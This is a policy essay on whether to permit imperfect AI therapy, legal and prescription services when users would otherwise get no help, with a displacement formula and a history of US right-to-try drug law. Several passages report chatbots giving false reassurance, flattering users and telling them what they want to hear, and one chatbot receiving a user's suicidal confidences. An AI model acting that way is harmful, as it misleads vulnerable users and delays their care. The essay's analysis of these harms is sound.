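# Regulating imperfect AI services when the realistic alternative is no service

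## What is the problem when there are not enough experts?

Medicine, psychotherapy and law require a state licence, and anyone who practises without one risks a penalty. In many places there are too few practitioners, or they charge more than most people can pay. Since the release of ChatGPT in 2022, AI systems have offered some of the same help for little or no money, but most of these services have not yet been shown to match a competent professional. Regulators have to decide what to do about a service that may be worse than an expert when many of its users have no access to one. Most of the evidence comes from the United States, where the shortage and the new services are both well documented.

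Kristen Johansson, a 32-year-old mother, saw the same counsellor for five years, through a parent's death, a divorce and long work on childhood trauma. Then the counsellor stopped taking insurance, and Johansson's cost per session rose from $30 to $275. She couldn't afford even a reduced rate, and referrals didn't lead to a new therapist. Six months later, according to WBHM's *With therapy hard to get, people lean on AI for mental health*, she still had no human therapist and was turning to ChatGPT every day, for $20 a month.

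### How many people go without

SAMHSA (2026), the US agency for mental health and substance use, estimated from a 2025 survey of more than 60,000 people aged 12 or older that 3.7 million Americans aged 12 to 17 had a major depressive episode in the previous year. Of these, 57.7% received some mental health treatment, leaving roughly 1.6 million who received none. This gap remains even though the share of adolescents with such an episode fell from 21% in 2021 to 15% in 2025, according to The Jed Foundation's *New Data on Teen and Young Adult Mental Health*.

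Not all of the 1.6 million looked for help and failed to find it. Among people who felt an unmet need for treatment, the most common reason SAMHSA recorded for going without was a belief that they should have coped on their own (72.9%). Cost was next (61.4%), and 44.9% did not know how or where to get treatment. A cheap phone service removes the obstacles of cost and search. It may also help those who think they should cope alone because they are ashamed to ask a person. Some people who do get treatment are poorly served too. KFF Health News' *Your New Therapist* quotes Tom Insel, a former head of the National Institute of Mental Health, as saying that 40% of people in care receive "minimally acceptable care".

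American courts rarely appoint a lawyer in a civil case. *Prosecutorial Guidance and Non-Prosecution Policies* (Bednarz, Byram and colleagues, 2026) puts the share of state civil cases with at least one self-represented party above 75%. That figure appears to be more than a decade old, from a National Center for State Courts (2015) study of 925,344 non-family civil cases that courts in ten urban counties closed between July 2012 and June 2013.

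Newer figures from Colorado's county courts show that the side without a lawyer is usually the one responding to the case. These courts mostly hear debt collection cases, along with evictions, restraining orders and name changes. In cases filed between July 2025 and June 2026, 96% of responding parties had no lawyer, compared with 17% of the parties that brought the case, according to the Colorado Judicial Branch's *Cases and Parties without Attorney Representation in Civil Cases* (2026). That is 174,580 people or businesses without a lawyer, usually facing an opponent who had one. The count excludes Denver and was taken in late July 2026, so some of them will have found a lawyer since.

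Free legal help falls far short of the need. Legal aid groups that receive federal money through the Legal Services Corporation (LSC) turn away 49% of the eligible people who ask for help, according to LSC's *$2 billion needed to address low-income Americans’ unmet civil legal needs*. In 2026, the income limit for a family of four is $41,250. Bednarz and colleagues count more than 100 million people who earn too much for legal aid but too little to afford a private lawyer. They write that to give every household with a legal need even some free assistance, each American attorney would have to go from about 30 unpaid hours a year to more than 900.

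Estimates of how many adults lack a regular source of medical care differ threefold. Mykyta and Weeks (2026), in *Source of Usual Health Care for Adults Age 18 and Older*, report that 90.3% of adults had a usual place to go when sick in 2024, leaving 9.7% without one. Jabbarpour (2026), in *2026 primary care scorecard shows continued underinvestment workforce strain*, gives 29.7% for 2023, from a different federal survey. Jabbarpour counts people who rely on an emergency room as having no usual source of care, but this can explain little of the gap, since only 1.7% of adults in the other survey named an emergency room as their usual place. Jabbarpour attributes such discrepancies to the wording of the questions.

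A figure in between is probably the most useful here. In the 2024 survey, about 21% of adults did not name a doctor's office, a health center or a veterans' clinic as their usual place of care. Some of them are young and healthy and have not looked for one. Among people under 35, 83.7% have a usual place to go, compared with 97.5% of those over 65. But supply also matters. Vermont has about 170 primary care clinicians per 100,000 people, and 15% of its adults have no usual source of care, according to Jabbarpour's figures. Nevada has 87 clinicians per 100,000, and the share is 31%.

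Many people already use AI for health advice. A March 2026 poll by KFF, a health policy research organization, found that 32% of American adults use AI for health information and advice, and 16% had used it for mental health in the past year (KFF 2026). Among those who used it for health, only 19% said the cost of seeing a provider was a major reason, and 18% said the same of not having a regular provider. Scarcity explains part of the demand, but many users could see a professional, and a rule written for people like Johansson will also apply to them.

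### Licensing, approval and the harm that neither can count

Governments have good reason to restrict these services, because clients usually cannot tell good advice from bad until it is too late. Governments rely on two main controls.

Licensing applies to people. A state board sets the training and examinations, hears complaints, and can take a licence away, and the state punishes those who practise without one. In the United States, the states hold this power over clinical work, and some now use it on AI (Aldhalimi, 2026, *Governing AI for Mental Health*). Illinois restricts what therapists may do with AI and enforces the restriction through its licensing department, with penalties of up to $10,000 per violation. Licensing also protects incumbents. Bednarz and colleagues say that the rules on legal practice keep out competitors as well as charlatans.

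Approval before sale applies to products. Before anyone may sell a new drug, its maker has to give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) evidence that the drug is safe and that it works. Medical devices face similar requirements, which are stricter for riskier devices. Software can be a medical device, and the FDA already regulates AI mental health tools that function as one.

Licensing and product review both start from a service that somebody has delivered or wants to sell. A licensing board opens a file when a client complains about a named practitioner, and the FDA reviews a named product and then collects reports of the injuries it causes. Someone who never found a therapist has no practitioner or product to complain about. Their depression may deepen, just as a tenant without a competent defence may be evicted or a patient's blood pressure prescription may lapse. Statistics record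 these harms as illnesses or lost cases, and no official traces them to a missing service. Officials can expect to answer for letting a bad service through, but they seldom hear from the people who would have benefited from a useful service they kept out.

Harm involving an AI service can leave a much fuller record than harm from having no service. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes a young woman, Rottenberg, who died by suicide after confiding for months in a ChatGPT therapist named Harry. Her family has nearly 1,800 pages of the conversation, which anyone investigating the death can read. Johansson's failed referrals left no comparable record. But Rottenberg also had a human therapist, who did not know that she was suicidal. The chatbot received confidences that a professional might have acted on, which comes close to displacement, the use of a weaker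 service by people who would otherwise have had a better one. A fair count would include both the harm of having no service and the harm of displacement, but the usual controls measure neither well.

In a memorandum on an AI service that renews prescriptions, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) argued that any safety analysis must weigh the harms that better access would reduce alongside the risks that the new service adds. It cited an estimate that links about 125,000 American deaths a year to patients not taking their medicines as prescribed. The principle is sound, but the estimate is too broad to show how much the service would help, because it covers every reason for missing a medicine, including forgetfulness and side effects. Nobody knows what share of those deaths easier renewal would prevent, and finding out requires running the service and measuring its effects.

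### Terms for partial permission

The *standard of care* is the level of skill and caution that the law or a profession expects of a competent practitioner. For example, a doctor who renews a diabetes drug for years without checking the patient's kidneys probably falls below it.

A *comparator* is what a service is judged against: ideal expert care, the care people actually get, or no care at all. Someone who says a flawed service is better than nothing is comparing it with no care. The choice of comparator can change the judgment. The Utah office first compared the AI renewals with those of a doctor who has the patient's full medical record. The AI had much less information, because it works from a record of past prescriptions. The office then compared it with emergency departments, telehealth firms and pharmacists, who often renew or prescribe without the full record, and judged the AI's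 information "comparable to, rather than substantially worse than" theirs. The office conceded that this second comparison makes the AI look better than it is, because an emergency doctor can examine the patient and a local pharmacist may remember them.

*Conditional permission* is legal permission to offer a service that does not meet the normal standard, with limits on matters such as who is eligible, what the service may do, who supervises it and when the permission ends. Such permission existed before AI. For example, a Utah pharmacist may refill a patient's current, non-controlled medicine without the prescriber's authorization, but only for 30 days or in the quantity last dispensed.

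A *regulatory sandbox* is a supervised trial in which a regulator suspends specified rules for approved providers and collects data. Doctronic, the company behind the AI renewals, has a sandbox agreement with Utah. In the first phase, a licensed physician reviews every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. The pilot tracks safety, cost and whether patients keep taking their medicines.

A *safe harbor* is a rule that protects a provider from specified liability if it meets listed conditions. Utah's 2025 law on mental health chatbots contains one for developers who adopt a set of clinical safety protocols. A regulator's promise not to prosecute protects a provider much less. Colorado's regulator of lawyers made such a promise in September 2025 for some providers of legal technology. As Bednarz and colleagues point out, a promise like this does not change the law, is no defence in a civil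 suit, and need not be honoured by the next regulator.

### Purpose-built tools and general-purpose chatbots

A purpose-built tool is an AI product that a company designs and offers for one professional service. Stanford HAI's *The Complexities of Governing Mental Health AI* (2026), a summary of a workshop at Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, gives Therabot and Ash as examples in mental health. People also use general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini as therapists and lawyers, though nobody designed them for either role. Marcus's *The new public defender* describes how Lynn White, who could not afford a lawyer, used ChatGPT and a similar service, Perplexity, in an eviction case after falling behind on payments for a mobile home in Long Beach, California.

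The boundary is unclear. Some companion chatbots are general-purpose models that play the part of a therapist. Wellness apps such as Wysa support people's mental health but make no medical claims, so the rules for medical devices do not apply to them.

The law often covers purpose-built tools and misses general ones, in large part because it depends on how a company presents its product. Whether software counts as a medical device depends largely on the use its maker intends, so an app sold as a treatment for depression is covered, while a general assistant is not, whatever its customers type. Licensing law applies to practitioners and to businesses that present what they sell as therapy or legal advice, and a general-purpose chatbot is neither on its face. As a result, the developer who names the problem, narrows the tool and hires clinicians or lawyers to check it has the most to fear from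 a regulator.

Stanford HAI warns that banning therapists from using AI may push people towards general chatbots, which are less tailored to mental health and have no clinician supervising them. Bednarz and colleagues describe a similar problem in law, where vague rules deter the makers of narrow tools that have a lawyer's oversight and a route to human help. Many people probably use unregulated services. OpenAI engineers told Insel that 5% to 10% of ChatGPT's users, then about 800 million, relied on it for mental health support. This would mean 40 to 80 million people, though the estimate is rough and second-hand.

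Purpose-built tools are not necessarily good. According to Stanford HAI, many of those for mental health lack validated outcomes, and researchers have rarely tested them rigorously. Bednarz and colleagues call legal tools narrower and better supervised, but that describes how developers commonly build them, not how clients fare. The gap in the law is also avoidable. Since November 2025, New York has required operators of AI companions, which are often sold for general use, to refer users to appropriate care when they detect signs of suicide risk. Such a duty depends on what happens in the conversation, so it applies even when the seller has made no medical claim.

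### Three broad answers

Legislators can prohibit the services. Then only licensed people may do the work, only approved products may assist them, and an AI system stays off the market until it meets the normal standard.

Regulators can let people use whichever AI services they choose and rely on the general law on fraud, negligence and defective products to deal with any harm afterwards.

Regulators can instead permit the services only for defined users and tasks, under supervision, and with a duty to collect and report results. The permission would expire on a set date unless the results justified renewing it.

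## When is a flawed service better than none?

The case for allowing an AI service that falls short of a professional usually rests on a short argument:

1. Many of the people who would use the service would otherwise get no help.
2. The service leaves those people better off than no help would, even after counting the harm it does.
3. The state should not forbid a service that leaves people better off than they would otherwise be.
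4. So the state should not forbid this service merely because a competent professional would do better.

Amitabha Palmer, an ethicist at MD Anderson Cancer Center, says that anyone judging a therapy chatbot has to ask "Compared to what?", because for many people the alternative is no mental health care at all (Kusterbeck, 2025, *Growing Ethical Concerns Surround AI Therapy Chatbots*).

Harold Demsetz gave a general version of this reasoning in *Information and Efficiency* (1969), which was aimed at fellow economist Kenneth Arrow, according to Econlib's *Harold Demsetz*. Demsetz complained that economists would find a gap between a real arrangement and an ideal one and conclude that the real one was inefficient. He called this the "nirvana approach" and wanted economists to compare arrangements that could actually exist. A passage in Conversable Economist's *Harold Demsetz dissecting the nirvana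 viewpoint* (2021) makes clear that they could still use the ideal as a yardstick, provided they compared every practical option with it and chose the one that came closest. On this view, a regulator who compares a chatbot with a good therapist must also compare staying on a waiting list with seeing that therapist.

Demsetz named three fallacies that the nirvana approach encourages, and all three appear in debates about AI services. A legislator who bans AI therapy, assuming its users will find a human therapist, commits the "grass is greener" fallacy. Someone who calls for more therapists without asking who will train and pay them commits the "free lunch" fallacy. A regulator who writes a rule that works only if people stop asking ChatGPT about their divorces commits the "people could be different" fallacy.

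Supporters of AI services can make the same mistake by comparing the real shortage with an imagined chatbot that never misses a suicide threat. The mistake is hard to avoid, and Cole (2013), in *Varieties of Comparative Institutional Analysis*, argues that Demsetz's own essay on property rights, published two years before his attack on Arrow, is a perfect example of the nirvana approach.

### How many users would have seen an expert?

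The argument above applies only to people who would otherwise have had nothing, but a service open to everyone also attracts people who would have seen a professional. If the service is worse than the professional, those people end up worse off, and their losses can cancel the gains to everyone else if enough of them switch.

Let *v* be the average value of the AI service compared with no service, harms included. Let *q* be the value of a human expert compared with no service, and *s* the share of users who would otherwise have had nothing. Suppose for now that everyone else would have had an expert. A user who would have had nothing gains *v*. A user who would have had an expert gets *v* and gives up *q*. The average gain per user is therefore

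*s* × *v* + (1 − *s*) × (*v* − *q*) = *v* − (1 − *s*)*q*

and the service helps on balance only if *s* is greater than 1 − *v*/*q*.

Suppose an expert is worth 10 and the AI service 4. The service then breaks even when *s*, the share of users who would otherwise have had nothing, is 0.6. If 90 of every 100 users would have had nothing, those 90 gain 4 each and the 10 who would have seen an expert lose 6 each, for an average gain of 3. If only 50 would have had nothing, 50 people gain 4 each and 50 lose 6 each, so the same service produces an average loss of 1.

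A better service can displace more users from other help and still do good on balance. At *v* = 8, it does so as long as more than a fifth of its users would otherwise have had nothing. If *v* is zero or negative, the service does no good on balance, whatever the value of *s*. Nobody has measured *v* and *q* on a common scale for these services, so the formula can't be used to settle any actual case. It is mainly useful for showing what a regulator needs to find out. For example, a trial that compares a chatbot with a waiting list estimates *v* but not *s*.

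The formula also gives no value to the expert's freed hour, which is too pessimistic where there is a queue. Stanford HAI notes that even Americans with insurance often wait months for a therapist. If a share *r* of the freed appointments goes to people who would have had none, the average gain per AI user, counting the benefit to those people, becomes *v* − (1 − *s*)(1 − *r*)*q*. With *s* and *r* both at 0.5, the example's loss of 1 becomes a gain of 1.5. But the displaced users still lose 6 each, and where the obstacle is price, as it was for Johansson, the freed hour may go to someone who could already afford it.

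Surveys give some indication of *s*, but no good estimate. West Health-Gallup's *Avoided healthcare visit due to AI-generated healthcare information (last 30 days)* reports on a late 2025 survey that asked Americans whether, in the past 30 days, AI advice had led them not to see a provider they "otherwise would have seen". That is close to a definition of displacement. Gallup estimates that about 14 million adults have skipped a visit after using AI. FOX 29's *AI shaping our health care decisions* gives the result as 14% of the people polled, but 14% of all American adults would be well over 30 million. The percentage therefore probably describes a narrower group and is not a safe estimate of 1 − *s*. Some of the skipped visits were probably also unnecessary, as when AI correctly told someone with a cold to rest.

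Most people who use AI for health do so alongside ordinary care. Among people who had used it for health in the past month, 59% had done so before an appointment and 56% after one, according to EMARKETER's *More consumers turn to AI for health as cost, access issues persist*. 14% said they could not pay for a visit, 16% said they could not get an appointment, and 27% said they did not want to pay. Those who did not want to pay are hard to classify, because *s* depends on what people would have done without AI, and some who could afford a doctor would have stayed at home.

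The share also varies between groups. Texas 2036's *AI is reshaping how some Americans get health information* reports that 38% of AI users under 30 in KFF's poll gave the lack of a regular provider or an available appointment as a major reason for using AI, compared with 6% of those aged 50 and over. The same app could easily help younger users and harm older ones. Restricting a service to people on a waiting list in effect raises *s*.

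Counting skipped visits also misses people like Rottenberg, who had a human therapist but confided in ChatGPT instead.

### When the alternative is another chatbot

People who cannot get professional help usually ask a relative, search the web or open a general-purpose chatbot instead. Nearly a quarter of American adults have used AI for emotional support or mental health advice, according to surveys cited in the Association for Psychological Science's *Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI*.

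To include them in the formula, let *w* be the average value, compared with no help, of whatever each user would otherwise have turned to. The average gain is then *v* − *w*.

Suppose again that a purpose-built therapy app is worth 4 and an expert 10. Without the app, 20% of its users would have seen an expert, 30% would have had nothing, and 50% would have used a general-purpose chatbot worth 3. Then *w*, the average value of what users would otherwise have had, is 3.5, and the app's average gain is only 0.5. Counting the chatbot users as having nothing would put the gain at 2, four times the correct figure. But if the chatbot does harm on average and is worth −1, *w* falls to 1.5 and the app's gain rises to 2.5.

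The case for permitting a purpose-built tool therefore depends a good deal on how well ChatGPT does the same job, which may change with each new model. Likewise, if a state bans the app but leaves the general-purpose chatbot available, the app's users lose *v* − *w* on average, which could be a large loss, a trivial one or even a gain.

### How help can leave people worse off

A flawed service can be worse than none, in which case *v* is negative. People who have no help today rarely remain without it. Those with worsening symptoms keep worrying, and many eventually tell a friend or call a clinic. A poor service can interrupt this process.

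A flawed service is most clearly worse than none when it gives false reassurance. A man with chest pain may stay at home if a chatbot tells him he is probably anxious, when fear alone would have sent him to an emergency department. A service can also cause harm more slowly, by delaying proper care. Palmer and Schwan (2025), in *Digital Mental Health Tools and AI Therapy Chatbots*, describe an app that claims to treat trauma and addiction by having users tap "energy meridians" on their bodies, a method widely considered pseudoscience. They think such delay is the app's most likely harm. Users can also grow dependent on a chatbot, turning to it at every anxious moment and never learning to cope without it. Some advice also leads to irreversible steps, such as signing away a legal claim.

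These harms are easy to miss. *Mental Health Innovation Is Scaling Faster Than Accountability*, a 2026 editorial, describes failure in mental health as "often quiet rather than spectacular". Jacobson, a researcher on the therapy chatbot Therabot, says in CNET's *Using AI as a Therapist?* that when a chatbot sounds confident and helpful, it gives a false sense of its competence, which makes harm harder to spot. Users' own reports are also a poor guide because a person can feel supported without changing, as Mahat-Shamir, Payes and Kagan argue in *Perceived Support Is Not Psychological Change*.

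Researchers know much more about which harms are possible than about how often they happen. SmarterArticles' *The Unproven Cure* (2026) describes a study led by Rachel Draelos in which 16 physicians graded four chatbots' answers to 222 questions of the kind patients ask. They judged 5% of Claude's answers and 13.5% of GPT-4o's unsafe. Those models are older than the ones people use now. The grades compare the answers with good medical advice, so they don't show whether patients would have been better off with no answer. SmarterArticles also covers an August 2026 review of 119 papers on the mental health harms of chatbots. The review lists 22 types of harm but describes the frequency of invented facts, bias and flattery, and their effects on users, as unclear.

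Averages are also a problem when the harm is rare and severe. Suppose a service gives each of a million users a small benefit and causes ten deaths. The average effect is positive unless one death outweighs the gains of 100,000 users. Some people will accept that trade, and others will deny that any number of small benefits can outweigh a death. A regulator who looks only at the average has assumed, without noticing, that they can.

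A trial is unlikely to reveal the deaths. At one death per 100,000 users, a trial of 300 people has about a 0.3% chance of including one, but the same rate among 50 million users means 500 deaths. An article in Tech Policy Press recounts a hearing where parents described such cases, including self-harm and deaths among children. Their testimony can alert officials to a danger that trials were too small to detect, but it cannot show how common it is. Lives saved by a chatbot are just as rare in trials and even less likely to come up at a hearing.

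### Could a chatbot therapist be worse in the long run?

Nir Eisikovits, who directs the Applied Ethics Center at UMass Boston, accepts that a chatbot therapist is probably better than nothing in the short term. But in GBH's *Why a chatbot therapist could be worse than no therapist at all* (2024), Eisikovits argues that people keep using these services and over time learn from them what a relationship is. Real friends are sometimes busy or disappointing, while a chatbot is always available and always sounds as if it cares about the user alone. People who get used to this may find human company unsatisfying, and Eisikovits asks why someone with a chatbot therapist would not also want a chatbot best friend or partner.

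Eisikovits also doubts that a chatbot can provide what makes therapy work. Therapists speak of a "therapeutic alliance", a bond of trust in which therapist and patient agree on what they are trying to achieve. A chatbot can say "I've been worried about you", but unlike a therapist, it can't mean it.

The interview's headline is stronger than its content, and *The Ethics of Automating Therapy* (Burley, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), a white paper that Eisikovits co-wrote the same year, is milder still. It recommends that experiments with chatbots in mental health continue. It cites studies in which users of two chatbots, Wysa and Woebot, rated their alliance with the software about as highly as patients rate theirs with human therapists. But it also cites an experiment in which people chatted with either a human or a chatbot, both following nearly the same script. Both reduced stress, but people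 felt better supported by the human. The paper notes that nobody has yet tested whether the benefits of apparent caring last.

Eisikovits is in effect claiming that *v* falls the longer a person uses the service, and may drop below zero. That is plausible but unproven, and it probably applies less to a six-week course of exercises than to an open-ended companion. Burley and colleagues suggest that a good chatbot might set boundaries, for instance by not being available around the clock. But limiting its hours would remove much of its appeal. According to PBS, about four in ten respondents in the Gallup survey wanted help outside business hours, and a person in distress at 3 a.m. may have nobody else to ask.

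The formula counts only users, so it leaves out part of the worry. Palmer told Kusterbeck that technologies which displace human activities may benefit individuals but not society, because the values those activities sustained disappear with them. This is an objection to the state permitting whatever leaves users better off. Another is that it would be unfair if poorer people ended up with a permanently lower standard.

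### Rules for people who will use chatbots anyway

Palmer and Schwan propose three criteria for judging any scheme of regulation. It must preserve easy and widespread access, because the promise of these tools was always that they reach people whom human therapists do not, rather than that they outperform those therapists. It must protect users from a wide range of risks, including bad treatment, loss of privacy and manipulation. And it must recognise that a large market already exists, in which people choose a tool and treat themselves without a clinician. Palmer and Schwan call this "digital self-medication", and regulation will not stop those who are determined to do it. On Character.ai, where users can design their own chatbots, one bot called "Psychologist" had received more than 18 million messages in the few months to January 2024.

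They find that neither an open market nor strict testing meets all three. In an open market, developers have more reason to spend on marketing than on evidence, and they can profit from an AI therapist that tells users what they want to hear. Lawsuits are a weak check because, if a treatment works for 70% of people, a user it fails can hardly prove that the product was at fault. Strict testing before sale removes many of these dangers but raises costs, which pushes developers towards common conditions and customers who can pay.

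Under the FDA's current approach, the health apps with the best evidence require a prescription and accompany ordinary treatment, so they go to patients who already have a clinician. Everyone else has to choose among apps that no regulator has checked. Palmer and Schwan call this the "funneling problem" and think the approach fails the people who need access most.

The proposed remedy would keep the FDA's system for prescription apps and add a voluntary certificate for the rest, covering safety, effectiveness, privacy and bias. App stores would have to display whether a product had gone through certification. Before using an uncertified or low-risk app, people would see a recommendation to take a free screening test for serious conditions, and every such app would have to detect signs of danger and direct users to crisis services. Independent auditors would keep checking certified products,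 which could lose their certification.

The plan does well on access but is weaker on protection. A certificate helps people who look for one, but Palmer and Schwan concede that it would not stop anyone from using a general-purpose chatbot or building their own therapist. By their own account of self-medication, many users do one or the other.

Two replies in the *Hastings Center Report*, the bioethics journal that published the article, take different positions. In *Governance of Direct-to-User Digital Mental Health Tools*, Panda and Binkley (2025) argue for less paternalism. They see users as autonomous people pursuing their own goals, and want developers to disclose their data, evidence and financial incentives so that users can weigh the trade-offs. They also support voluntary certification with collective liability, which would give the certificate more force. Disclosure alone seems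 less promising, because someone in a depressive episode is poorly placed to judge the evidence.

*The Ethics of Humanlikeness in AI Therapy Chatbots* focuses on how these chatbots simulate a relationship that carries ethical duties, such as those a therapist owes a patient, without being able to fulfil them. The reply recommends standards for how humanlike the chatbots may be, and says that nobody should promote them as capable of a therapeutic relationship until there is more evidence about their long-term effects. These limits would address part of Eisikovits's worry without taking the service away from people who have nothing else. A regulator could also apply them to a general-purpose chatbot whenever it starts to act as a therapist.

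## What did compassionate use and right-to-try laws achieve?

Drug regulators faced a similar problem long before chatbots existed. A patient who has run out of approved treatments may want a drug that is still in trials, when the alternative is often death. American law offers two routes to such a drug: expanded access, also known as compassionate use, which requires the FDA's consent, and the right-to-try law that Congress passed in 2018, which doesn't. Both have been available for eight years, so comparing them gives some idea of how much the FDA was keeping patients from treatment.

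### How expanded access grew out of the AIDS crisis

Before 1987, the FDA's rules on experimental drugs did not mention using them as treatment, though some patients got them informally. AIDS made this informal arrangement hard to sustain, because thousands were dying of a disease with no good treatment and activists wanted drugs before the trials had finished. In May 1987 the FDA created a formal way for large groups of patients to get experimental drugs if they had a serious disease and no satisfactory alternative. The drug had to be in a controlled trial or have completed its trials, and its maker had to be actively seeking approval. Activists wanted more, and in October 1988 the campaign group ACT UP surrounded the agency's headquarters.

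The 1987 rules also let a doctor obtain a drug for a single patient in an emergency, but set no criteria. Critics complained that access went mainly to people with cancer or HIV, and to those whose clinics knew how to ask. Congress responded in 1997 by writing expanded access into statute. FDA's *Expanded Access to Investigational Drugs for Treatment Use* (2009), the rule behind the present system, then set criteria for single patients, intermediate-sized groups and large populations.

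The FDA estimated that a doctor needed eight hours to complete its original application form for compassionate use. A shorter form for single patients, finalized in 2016, takes about 45 minutes, according to *Expanded Access and Right to Try*, a report for Congress (Bodie, 2021).

### What a patient has to show

To qualify for expanded access, a patient must have a serious or immediately life-threatening disease. FDA's current guidance, *Expanded Access to Investigational Drugs for Treatment Use* (2026), defines "immediately life-threatening" as a stage at which death is reasonably likely within months, or at which premature death is likely without early treatment. A serious disease need only have a substantial effect on daily life that persists or recurs, so patients who are not dying can also qualify.

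The patient must also have no comparable or satisfactory alternative and be unable to join a trial. These requirements push *s* in the earlier formula, the share of users who would otherwise have had nothing, close to 1. Displacement is then a minor worry, provided doctors are honest about the alternatives.

The expanded access regulation, reproduced in LegalFix's *Requirements for all expanded access uses*, requires that the potential benefit justify the potential risks. The doctor must also judge that the drug probably poses no greater risk than the disease. A side effect that would rule out a treatment for eczema may be acceptable to someone with months to live. The FDA asks for more evidence as the number of patients grows. For a medium-sized group, it wants enough safety data to justify a trial of about the same size, plus early signs that the drug works or a plausible reason to think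 it would. For a large population, the drug must be in a controlled trial meant to support approval, or have completed its trials.

Finally, treating the patient must not interfere with trials that could lead to approval. If people could get the drug from their own doctor, fewer would join a trial that might give them a placebo, and it would take longer to learn whether the drug works. This condition protects future patients, but it sometimes prevents the patient requesting the drug from getting it.

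### Who has to agree

A doctor usually applies on the patient's behalf. The doctor also has to obtain informed consent, keep records and report harms. An ethics board, which American hospitals call an institutional review board, checks that the patient's rights and welfare are protected. Since 2017, a single board member has been able to approve treatment for one patient without a full board meeting.

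The FDA has up to 30 days to review a new application. Peter Lurie, then an FDA official, testified that the median for non-emergency requests was four days in the early 2010s. In an emergency, an official can authorise treatment over the phone to start at once. The doctor then has five working days to tell the ethics board and 15 to send the FDA the paperwork.

The FDA's review can draw on safety information that a doctor could not find alone. Companies must tell the agency about harms in their trials, and much of that information is confidential. Alison Bateman-House, an ethicist at New York University, told FactCheck.org that the agency uses it to require changes to proposed treatment plans (*No Evidence for Trump's Right to Try Claim*, 2026).

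Patients can get the drug only if its maker agrees to supply it, and the FDA cannot force a company to do so. The company may charge for the direct costs of providing the drug, but not for development costs or profit.

### Is there a constitutional right to an unproven drug?

Some patients thought they should not need the FDA's consent. The father of a young woman with cancer founded the Abigail Alliance after she had tried and failed to get an experimental drug. In 2003 the group asked the FDA to let companies sell drugs to terminally ill patients after Phase 1, the first stage of human testing. A Phase 1 trial usually has 20 to 80 participants and mainly tests whether a drug is safe enough to study further. The FDA replied that the plan would give "almost total weight to the goal of early availability".

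The Alliance sued, arguing that the Constitution's guarantee of due process, which protects life and liberty, gave these patients a right to the drugs. A district court rejected the argument in 2004, but a divided appeals panel accepted it in 2006. The full appeals court in Washington rejected it by eight votes to two in August 2007, as FDA Law Blog's *D.C. Circuit Court Rules in Abigail Alliance Case* (2007) reports.

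A right that the Constitution does not name has special protection only if it is "deeply rooted in this Nation's history and tradition". In *Abigail Alliance for Better Access to Developmental Drugs v. von Eschenbach*, the Alliance pointed out that until 1962 the government had left doctors to judge whether a drug worked. Judge Griffith (2007), writing for the majority, replied that governments had regulated drug safety for much longer, beginning with a Virginia law of 1736, and that passing Phase 1 does not show a drug to be safe. Pfizer's heart drug torcetrapib, for example, had reached a trial of more than 15,000 people when the company stopped the trial because patients taking the drug were dying at a higher rate than those on a placebo.

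The Alliance also relied on older legal principles, including self-defence and the rule against stopping someone from giving another person necessary aid. Griffith answered that nobody could call a drug necessary before knowing whether it worked, and that most experimental drugs provide no benefit.

Judge Rogers and Chief Judge Ginsburg dissented, arguing that the right at stake was the right to try to save one's own life. They accused the majority of confusing what is necessary with what is sufficient. An experimental drug may well fail, but a patient with no other treatment has no chance without one. This logic is sound, but it does not show that any particular drug offers a chance worth taking. A toxic drug can also take away the months a dying patient had left.

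Because the majority found no fundamental right, the FDA needed only a rational basis for its policy, and protecting patients from potentially unsafe drugs was enough. In 2008 the Supreme Court declined to hear an appeal. The ruling left legislators free to widen access, and campaigners turned to them.

### What the Right to Try Act changed

The Goldwater Institute, a free-market research and litigation group, wrote a model bill and took it to state legislatures. By spring 2018, 40 states had passed right-to-try laws, and President Trump signed the federal Act on 30 May. It left expanded access in place and added a second route beside it. The main differences, drawn from Bodie, are these:

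| | Expanded access | Right to try |
|---|---|---|
| Illness | Serious or immediately life-threatening | Life-threatening |
| Alternatives | No satisfactory treatment and no place in a trial | Approved treatments exhausted and no place in a trial of the drug |
| Drug | In any phase of testing | Past Phase 1, unapproved for any use, still in development |
| Consent of FDA and ethics board | Required | Not required |
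| Patient's consent | Must meet detailed federal rules | Must be in writing, but the Act does not define it |
| Serious, unexpected harms | Prompt reports to the FDA | Yearly reports to the FDA |
| Price | Direct costs only | Direct costs only |

The Act's term "life-threatening" covers more people than it may seem to. Scott Gottlieb, who then ran the FDA, wanted the Act to say "terminal illness" instead, because many chronic conditions, such as diabetes and heart disease, threaten life but are manageable with treatment. The requirement to have exhausted approved treatments should exclude most people with these conditions, but the patient's own doctor certifies that it has been met, and no official checks.

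Two provisions dealt with companies' fears. The first bars the FDA from holding right-to-try patients' outcomes against a drug or using them to delay its approval, unless the company asks the agency to use the data or the agency decides that they are critical to judging the drug's safety and explains why in writing. This matters to companies because patients who ask for experimental drugs are often very ill, and it can be hard to tell whether the drug or the disease made them worse.

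The second provision protects companies from lawsuits over harm from the drug or a refusal to supply it. Doctors have similar protection, except in cases such as gross negligence or reckless misconduct. Bodie contrasts this with the childhood vaccine programme, in which the government shields manufacturers but compensates people who are injured. An injured right-to-try patient has lost most of the ability to sue and gets no such compensation. Insurers do not have to pay for the drug or for treating its side effects.

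### How many people used each route

In fiscal years 2019 to 2023, the FDA received 17,964 applications for a new single-patient use and allowed 17,806 of them, or 99%, according to the latest figures in its *Expanded Access (Compassionate Use) Submission Data*. Demand was unusually high in fiscal 2020, when the agency received 9,242 applications, compared with about 2,200 a year in the other four years. More than 6,000 of the 2020 applications were emergency requests to the centre that regulates blood products and vaccines. Most of these were probably for the plasma of recovered COVID-19 patients, which the FDA later allowed more widely under an emergency authorization. A parallel scheme for medical devices had a similar approval rate.

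Use of right to try is much harder to measure. Companies have to tell the FDA each year how many patients they treated, but the law requires the agency to publish only the number of drugs, each of which could have gone to one patient or to hundreds. FDA's *Right to Try Annual Reporting Summary* lists 12 drugs from May 2018 to the end of 2022, four in 2023 and five in 2024. The total is 21, or fewer if a company supplied the same drug in more than one period. The agency has not published a figure for 2025.

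President Trump has said repeatedly that the right-to-try law saved thousands of lives. The White House gave FactCheck.org no evidence for this when asked, and the FDA did not respond to a request for the number of patients. Holly Fernandez Lynch, a medical ethicist at the University of Pennsylvania, knows of "a handful of reported cases". That is too few to support the president's claim, but it includes only cases that became public, so the true number of patients is probably higher.

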